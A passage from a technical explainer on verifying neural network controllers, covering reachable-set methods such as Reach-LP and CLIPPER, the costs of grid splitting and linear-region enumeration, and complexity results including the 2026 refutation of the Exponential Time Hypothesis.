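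Merging can also fail where following succeeds. Suppose the state has two variables, starts in a square, and rotates by 45 degrees at each step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the wrapping effect described earlier has made the merged box at least 16 times as wide. A finer grid doesn't help, because it also covers the corners of the box, which the system can't reach. If we instead follow the 10,000 cells of a 100 by 100 grid, each cell's box also becomes 16 times as wide, but because each cell started at a hundredth of the square's width, the union of the boxes is only 15 percent wider than the true set.

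With n state variables, M segments per variable and T steps, merging and following each take T × M^n computations in total, while re-splitting takes M^(nT) in the last step alone. For two variables, four segments each and five steps, merging or following takes 80 computations, and re-splitting takes about 1.1 million over all five steps.

### Memory adds inputs

*Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models of Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2018) uses merging. The network is a model of the plant, not a controller. It predicts the next state from recent states and control signals, and each of these values is another input.

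A model that uses the latest value and d earlier values of each of p signals has p(d + 1) inputs. With two signals and no earlier values, the model has two inputs, so a grid with 20 segments per input has 400 cells. Adding two earlier values of each signal gives it six inputs, and the grid then has 64 million cells at every step.

The method also treats the remembered states as independent, because it combines their separate ranges into one input set. Some grid cells then describe histories that can't happen, such as a slow object jumping from one end of its range to the other in a single step.

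### The magnetic-levitation test

Xiang and colleagues tested their method on a model of a magnet floating above an electromagnet. The network has eight hidden tanh neurons and predicts the magnet's height from its previous height and the previous current. The height started between 4 and 5 millimetres, and the current could take any value from 0.1 to 1.1 amperes at each step.

The coarse grid had 5 segments per input, or 25 cells per step, and took 0.049 seconds. The fine grid had 20 segments per input, or 400 cells per step, and took 0.474 seconds, about ten times as long for 16 times as many cells. Between steps 40 and 50, the lower limit on the height was still falling towards 0.6 with the coarse grid but held steady at about 0.7 with the fine one. This looks like the threshold in the small example, where a grid that is too coarse adds error faster than the system removes it.

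All 200 simulated trajectories stayed inside both enclosures. The test didn't check a safety specification, so it shows how the enclosures compare but not whether either is tight enough to be useful.

### Sixteen subsets for a double integrator

Reach-LP, the method in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), follows each starting cell separately. It uses linear relaxation to bound the controller's action by linear functions of the state x, then substitutes these functions into the plant's equations before finding the extremes, so terms in x can cancel. In the small example, x − 0.5x becomes 0.5x, and the bounds are exact for any cell that doesn't have zero in its interior.

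They tested it on a double integrator, which is an object whose controller sets its acceleration:

new position = position + speed + 0.5u
new speed = speed + u

The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The main competitor was Reach-SDP, which bounds the controller and plant together using semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that is slower but gives tighter bounds. The table gives the results from the journal version, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. The error is the extra area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states.

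| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, plant bounded separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Simulation-guided intervals, plant bounded separately | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 subsets | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 subsets | 670.26 s | 12 |

With the starting set split into 16 subsets, Reach-LP's error was about a sixth of Reach-SDP's, and it took about 1/160 of the time. Splitting made Reach-LP take about 16 times as long but divided its error by 47. Bounding the plant and network together reduced the error even more than splitting did. CROWN with the plant bounded separately took about as long as Reach-LP on the whole starting set, but its error was about 400 times as large.

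The conference paper reports a smaller speedup for Reach-LP because its code called an optimisation solver, while the journal version uses a formula that gives the same bounds. With 16 subsets, Reach-LP took 9.87 seconds and had an error of 19.87, while Reach-SDP took 20.31 seconds and had an error of 206. Reach-LP was therefore about ten times tighter in about half the time. One of the paper's captions swaps these ratios, describing Reach-LP as ten times faster and twice as tight.

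Splitting the starting set also made a proof possible. In the conference paper, the position had to stay below 0.35, and both variables had to be within 0.25 of zero after five steps. Everett and colleagues report that Reach-LP failed to prove this on the whole starting set but succeeded when the set was split into 16 subsets.

With two variables, 16 subsets are enough to divide each variable's range into four segments. On a drone with six state variables, 16 subsets took 1.7 seconds but were too few to halve every variable's range even once. Dividing each range into four segments would create 4,096 subsets and take about seven and a half minutes at the same speed. The journal version also uses Reach-LP without splitting to bound a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables, in about 25 seconds. Halving every variable's range once in that model would create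 about 10^81 subsets.

The greedy splitting described earlier also works in a feedback loop. The journal version compares each box's reachable sets with simulated trajectories and stops splitting a box only when its computed sets lie inside the simulated range at every step.

### Bounding continuous motion with one simulation

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) deals with continuous motion directly. The method uses the lower and upper ends of each state variable's range as the variables of a larger system, called the embedding system, so a plant with n state variables gives an embedding system with 2n. Simulating this system once gives a box at every moment that contains all the states the real system could be in.

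This works because a moving state can leave a box only through one of its faces. The upper end of a variable's range therefore has to rise at least as fast as the variable could rise at any state on the upper face. To bound this speed, the method can fix the variable at its upper end instead of letting it vary over its whole range, which gives tighter bounds than ordinary interval arithmetic. The method uses CROWN to bound the controller's outputs, but any sound bounding method would work.

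Each cell needs only one simulation, so Jafarpour and colleagues can partition the state space into many cells, with settings that trade tighter bounds against running time. They tested the method on a vehicle avoiding obstacles and on a linear model of a drone, and report that it matches the leading method for linear systems that move in discrete steps. Their toolbox, immrax, limits the number of cells in one standard navigation problem by splitting only the two position variables, 15 ways each, and not the heading or speed.

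### Branch and bound over the whole loop

Re-splitting every box at every step is wasteful, but re-splitting a few well-chosen ones can be worthwhile. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, does this with branch and bound:

1. It joins copies of the network and the plant into one long computation covering all T steps.
2. It bounds each nonlinear term in the plant at the points of a grid, then encloses the term between two linear functions.
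3. It runs linear relaxation through the plant and the network together.
4. If the bounds don't settle the question, it splits either the range of a state variable, at any time step, or the range of a neuron. It picks the split with the largest estimated effect on the bound.

By default, CLIPPER encloses the states in a new box after every step, which is quick but discards information about how later states depend on earlier ones. If the safety check fails at some step, CLIPPER bounds that step again using linear functions of the starting state, which preserve this information.

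When CLIPPER could split the set at any step instead of only at the start, the final set's volume was 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller, with 96 pieces in both cases. The running time rose by 15 to 25 percent.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural network control systems. They compared it with five other tools: CORA, immrax, CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. The last two encode the whole loop as a mixed-integer program. The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems. A dash means the tool didn't succeed, and "n/a" means it couldn't handle the problem.

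| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | n/a |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | n/a |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | n/a |
| Airplane (reachable sets only) | 12 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | n/a |
| Quadrotor | 12 | – | – | – | n/a |

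CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA 8, immrax 7, and the other three tools 4 each. Four of the problems CLIPPER solved, including the airplane, have specifications that don't hold, so it only had to compute reachable sets for them. The largest systems it proved safe have six state variables. CORA was faster on problems that involve turning, such as the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because its zonotopes can rotate with the reachable set while CLIPPER's boxes can't.

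The number of state variables doesn't fully explain which problems are hard. Spacecraft docking has only four and a linear plant, yet no tool solved it. Part of the reason may be that its starting set is 36 units wide in each position variable, compared with 0.05 for the unicycle.

CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split in these tests. The unicycle controller has 500 hidden neurons, but only seven were undecided in the first pass, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant. For controllers like these, splitting state variables remains more useful. All the results are for versions of the problems that move in fixed time steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps.

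Controllers that use camera images are harder to verify, even with few state variables. Akinwande and colleagues also tested an emergency braking system with two state variables, the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. A second network generates the camera image from the distance and four random numbers that change at every step, so a proof that covers m steps at once has 2 + 4m inputs. An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the state space into a 100 by 100 grid and could cover at most three steps at once, or 14 inputs. It left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided.

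CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those cells, in experiments that took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor. One of its methods relied on simple physics and needed no analysis of the network, since drag alone will stop the car in time if it is far enough away. More than a quarter of the grid, 2,752 cells, remained undecided.

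## Is exponential cost unavoidable?

Exponential growth is unavoidable for a method that can only run the network, because in the worst case it needs about as many runs as a uniform grid has boxes. Nobody has proved this for methods that read the weights. The known exact methods are still exponential in the number of inputs, and there are good reasons to doubt that any method is fast on every network. But those reasons rest on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

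### When we can only run the network

Suppose a network has one output and n inputs between 0 and 1, and we can't see its weights. We know only a Lipschitz constant L, so the output changes by at most Lr when each input changes by at most r. We want to find input values that give an output within e of the maximum.

A grid search can find a point where the output is within e of the maximum. With p segments per input, every point is within 1/(2p) of the centre of its cell, so the output at that point is at most L/(2p) higher than at the centre. If p is L/(2e), rounded up, this difference is at most e, so the centre with the highest output is within e of the maximum. The search takes about (L/(2e))^n runs of the network.

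No method can do much better. Let p be L/(2e) rounded down, and divide the box into p^n cells. Suppose every run returns 0. If a method uses fewer than p^n points, including the one it finally picks, at least one cell has none of them in its interior. The network's output could be zero everywhere except in that cell, where it rises with slope L to a peak of height L/(2p) at the centre. This height is at least e. Every run would still return 0, so the method would pick the same point, where the output is 0, and miss the maximum by at least e.

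With L = 2 and e = 0.1, p is 10, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes at least 100,000 runs with five inputs and 10 billion with ten. A grid with that many cells guarantees an error of at most 0.1. The first chapter of Yurii Nesterov's textbook *Introductory Lectures on Convex Optimization* (2004) proves this standard optimisation result.

Choosing each point in light of earlier results doesn't help, because every run returns 0 until one hits the bump, so the earlier results don't show where it is. Choosing at random helps very little. If the bump is equally likely to be in any of 10 billion cells, a billion runs have at most a 10 percent chance of finding it. The argument also applies to safety proofs, since a method that must rule out outputs of e or more has to check every cell. But this is a worst case, and Bachoc and colleagues' integral shows how many fewer runs a function can need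 when most of its values are far below the maximum.

Knowing that the function is a small ReLU network doesn't help either, because a small ReLU network can compute the bump. If the bump's centre is c, its height at x is L × ReLU(1/(2p) − max|x_i − c_i|). About 4n neurons are enough to compute this, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). But anyone who can read the weights can find the bump immediately, because the coordinates of c appear in the first layer's biases.

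The argument also takes L as given. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The product γ is always a valid L, but in the example network γ is 2, while the smallest valid L is 0.

### Counting the linear regions

If we know the network's weights, we can use its linear regions, the parts of the input space where no neuron switches between active and inactive. A linear program finds the network's exact maximum in each region. If we can list all the regions, we can verify the network with no tolerance and no error.

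A first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface, which is a line when there are two inputs. With k neurons there are k such surfaces, and they cut n-dimensional space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k. Three lines, for example, cut a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces, although three neurons have eight patterns of active and inactive. For a fixed number of inputs, the sum grows like k^n.

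Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the regions one layer at a time:

1. Start with the whole input space as a single region.
2. Within each region, every neuron in the next layer has a linear function of the input as its value before activation. Use the surfaces where these functions are zero to cut the region into pieces.
3. Drop any piece with zero volume, which a linear program can check.
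4. For each remaining piece, record its boundaries and the linear function that the network computes on it so far. Repeat from step 2 for the next layer.

Each hidden layer can multiply the number of regions by about k^n, so a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has at most on the order of k^((ℓ−1)n) regions. Froese and colleagues write this as n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the width and d is the number of inputs. To verify a specification made of linear limits on the outputs, the algorithm solves one linear program for each limit in each region.

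The same list gives the exact reachable set, because each region's linear function maps the part of its region inside X to one polyhedron of outputs. In the small network from the start, y₁ switches along a line from (1/3, 0) to (1/6, 1), and y₂ along a line from (2/3, 0) to (5/6, 1). These lines don't cross inside the unit square, so they divide it into three regions. The middle region produces the diagonal strip, and the outer two produce segments along the axes. The fourth pattern, with both neurons inactive, occurs only where x₂ is below −1.

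### Regions and boxes compared

The number of inputs is in the exponent for both methods. For a grid, the base is the number of segments per input, which depends on γ and the tolerance. For enumeration, the base is the width of the network, and the number of hidden layers multiplies the exponent. The table compares enumeration for a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to a grid with 20 segments per input.

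| Inputs | Linear regions, at most | Grid boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 400 |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 13 billion | 1.0 × 10^13 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 784 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about 10^1020 |

The number of regions stops growing once there are as many inputs as neurons, because the number of neurons limits the number of activation patterns. With 50 neurons, that limit is 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15. Each region also requires solving a linear program, which is much slower than one pass of interval bounds.

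Making the tolerance ten times smaller can multiply the number of boxes by 10^n, but it doesn't change the number of regions. Enumeration can also prove a network safe when its outputs touch the unsafe region. No grid could do this for the example network, but enumeration needs only a single linear program because the network has one region in the unit box.

The upper bound on the number of regions to enumerate grows exponentially with depth. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each layer can multiply the number of regions by up to about 2.4 million, so the bound for the whole network is about 2 × 10^38. The true number may be much smaller, since most cuts miss most regions, but the bound is too large to guarantee that enumeration is practical.

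Researchers still use region-by-region methods where an exact answer is worth the effort. *Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies the stability of controlled systems by checking, in each linear region of a Lyapunov network, that the energy falls at every state. The system's dynamics are nonlinear, so the check in each region is harder than a linear program.

### Why verification is NP-hard

A cleverer method might use the weights without listing the regions. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which is the main reason to doubt that any method is fast on every network. A short construction shows why the problem is NP-hard.

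3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether we can set v true-or-false variables so that m clauses all hold. Each clause is a condition such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". No known algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. If one existed, we could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

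Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. The example clause becomes the neuron ReLU(b − a − c). At the corners of the box, where every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To discourage inputs between 0 and 1, add a penalty for each one:

m × (x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5))

The bracket is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network outputs the sum of all the clause neurons and penalties.

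Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 changes each clause neuron by at most the total distance its three inputs move. A variable appears in at most m clauses, so the penalties that rounding removes are at least as large as any increase in the clause neurons. Rounding therefore never increases the output, and the lowest output is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment can leave false. This means the output reaches 0 somewhere if all the clauses can be true together, and is at least 1 everywhere otherwise.

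So any verifier that can decide whether the output stays above 0.5 can solve 3-SAT. The network has only one hidden layer, with m + 2v neurons. A looser tolerance doesn't make the problem easy, because bounds with an error below 0.5 are enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because we can check a proposed unsafe input by running the network. The opposite question, whether every input is safe, is coNP-complete, which is the term *Hyperlyve* uses for its stability condition. The two questions are equally hard for an ordinary algorithm, since answering one answers the other.

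NP-hardness alone doesn't make exponential running time unavoidable. If P and NP are different, no verifier runs in polynomial time on every network, but a running time of 2^√n, where n is the number of inputs, would still be possible. With 100 inputs, 2^√n is 1,024, while 2^n is about 10^30.

### Few inputs and a large network

In the 3-SAT network, the number of inputs grows with the size of the formula. A controller may have only five inputs even if its network is large, so for control it matters more how the amount of computation grows with the size of the network when n stays small.

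Enumeration takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs n, but the degree of the polynomial grows with n. With one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the number of regions by about 32 for five inputs and 1,024 for ten. We would prefer a running time of f(n) × S^c, where S is the size of the network, f is any function of n, and c is a fixed number. Doubling the size of the network would then multiply the time by the same factor for any number of inputs. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT.

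Some questions about ReLU networks are in this class. An earlier result, which Froese and colleagues cite, gives an algorithm that checks whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. Its running time is (n + 1)^n times a polynomial. Whether verification had such an algorithm was an open problem in 2025. Froese and colleagues show that verification is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer, so such an algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist.

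The standard W[1]-hard problem is Clique, which asks whether a graph with V vertices contains q vertices that are all joined to each other, such as q people in a social network who all know one another. Trying every group of q vertices takes about V^q steps. Many researchers have looked for an algorithm that takes f(q) × V^c steps and found none. The assumption that none exists is written FPT ≠ W[1]. Calling verification W[1]-hard means that an algorithm for verification that takes f(n) × S^c steps would give an f(q) × V^c algorithm for Clique.

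Froese and colleagues prove this by turning a version of Clique into a network with only q inputs. Each vertex has one of q colours, and the clique must contain one vertex of each. The construction works roughly like this:

1. Give every vertex a whole number as its label, so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. The labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property.
2. Use one input for each colour. Setting an input to a vertex's label selects that vertex, and values between labels carry a penalty.
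3. For each pair of inputs, reward the sum if it matches the two labels at the ends of an edge. Sums are unique, so a match identifies the edge.

The highest possible output is q + q(q − 1)/2 if the graph contains the clique, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Keeping the number of inputs equal to q was the hard part. The 3-SAT construction would not work here because it needs many more inputs.

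Deeper networks are harder still to verify. With ℓ layers, the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard, which makes it at least as hard as problems that researchers believe are even less likely than Clique to have an f(n) × S^c algorithm.

If FPT ≠ W[1], these results rule out a verifier that takes 2^n × S³ steps on every network, and even one that takes 2^(2^n) × S³. They don't rule out one that takes S^√n steps, because the exponent of S grows with n.

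These results also don't rule out fast verification when γw/τ stays below some fixed number C. A uniform grid then has at most C^n boxes, and checking each one takes time proportional to the number of weights, so the grid method itself runs in f(n) × S^c time. This bound doesn't apply to Froese and colleagues' networks because their labels can grow as fast as the cube of the number of vertices, and the range of each input has to grow with them.

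### Hard with a single input

Froese and colleagues also show that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input, if the number of layers can grow, so the number of inputs isn't the only source of difficulty.

Repeated folding can make the cost exponential even with one input. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it 20 times gives 2^19 peaks and about a million linear pieces, from only 40 neurons. A grid for this network has only one input to divide, but γ is 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15, so the exponential cost is in the number of segments along that input.

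Bounding the output of a feedback loop can be hard for the same reason, because the loop applies the same network repeatedly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks with no layer wider than four neurons. Approximating their worst output over T steps, to within any fixed error below 1/4, is NP-hard even if the running time may grow polynomially with T. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it for every such network.

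### What the refuted hypothesis supported

To show how fast the cost must grow, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), because neither P ≠ NP nor FPT ≠ W[1] determines the growth rate. ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables takes at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

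If ETH holds, verification must take time exponential in the number of inputs, because the 3-SAT network has one input per variable. A verifier that handled every network with n inputs and size S in 2^√n steps, times a polynomial in S, would contradict ETH. ETH also rules out finding a clique of q vertices in a graph with V vertices in f(q) × V^√q steps, or with any other exponent that grows more slowly than q. Froese and colleagues used this to argue that no verifier can run in S^√n steps either. They concluded that listing all the linear regions is essentially optimal when the number of layers is fixed.

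ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes fewer steps than the hypothesis allows. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 without human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to a power of order

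v × log log v / √(log v)

which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of v. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary refutation in 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

The claim that enumeration is optimal has therefore lost its support, though it could still be true. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH may still hold even though ETH doesn't. He also notes that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing ones for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Verification faces the same obstacle if we have to translate a network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables.

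This algorithm won't make verifiers faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What can replace it

An older assumption gives almost the same result for the 3-SAT network. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, allows algorithms slightly faster than exponential but not much faster. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(v^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent is smaller than v but larger than v^c for every such c once v is large enough.

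If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no verifier can handle every network with n inputs within 2^(n^0.99) steps times a polynomial in the network's size. The running time could then be slightly below exponential, but not far below. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement for the hypothesis, under which 2^(n^δ) steps would be too few for some δ between 0 and 1. That would still rule out polynomial time, but it might allow 2^√n steps.

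The W-hardness proofs don't depend on ETH. They show how to turn one problem into another, and those constructions still work. But refuting ETH weakens the evidence for FPT ≠ W[1], because ETH implied it. *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011) explains that ETH is equivalent to a similar statement, FPT ≠ M[1], so the refutation shows that every problem in the class M[1] has an f × S^c algorithm.

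But M[1] lies inside W[1], so W[1] could be hard even if M[1] is easy. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* still uses FPT ≠ W[1] as a working assumption and recovers many of the results that used to depend on ETH. This assumption implies P ≠ NP, so it is the stronger of the two. It may also be much harder to prove, according to Bottesch (2017), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*.

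FPT ≠ W[1] is not enough to support Froese and colleagues' claim about enumeration, because it does not rule out a running time of S^√n. Molter describes a possible substitute, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Szeider also proposed. It concerns a graph whose vertices form a square with k rows and k columns, where the problem is to find a clique with one vertex in each row. Trying every choice takes k^k attempts. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

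Szeider shows that this hypothesis again rules out solving Clique in V^√q steps. Combined with Froese and colleagues' construction, it would rule out verification in S^√n steps and make enumeration essentially optimal again. The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. The new 3-SAT algorithms aren't known to refute it, and Brunner and colleagues note that a recent faster algorithm for Clique improves only the constant in the exponent. But attempts to refute ETH had also failed until October.

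### Networks that are easier than the worst case

All these results are about the worst case. They show that a method that is fast on every network would also solve problems that look very hard, and their proofs use networks built to encode formulas or graphs. A trained network may have no such structure. Zhou and colleagues' verifier needed about 18,000 boxes per proof on the ACAS Xu networks, although the limit on the number of regions is 2 × 10^38.

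Some networks are provably easier to bound. If every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, the output is a convex function of the inputs, so its graph never bends downward. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the corners. A box with n inputs has 2^n corners, so 2^n runs of the network give the exact maximum, however wide or deep the network is. With 20 inputs, that is about a million runs. One linear program finds the exact minimum. Froese and colleagues show that one version of the Lipschitz constant can also be computed in polynomial time for these networks, although it is NP-hard in general.
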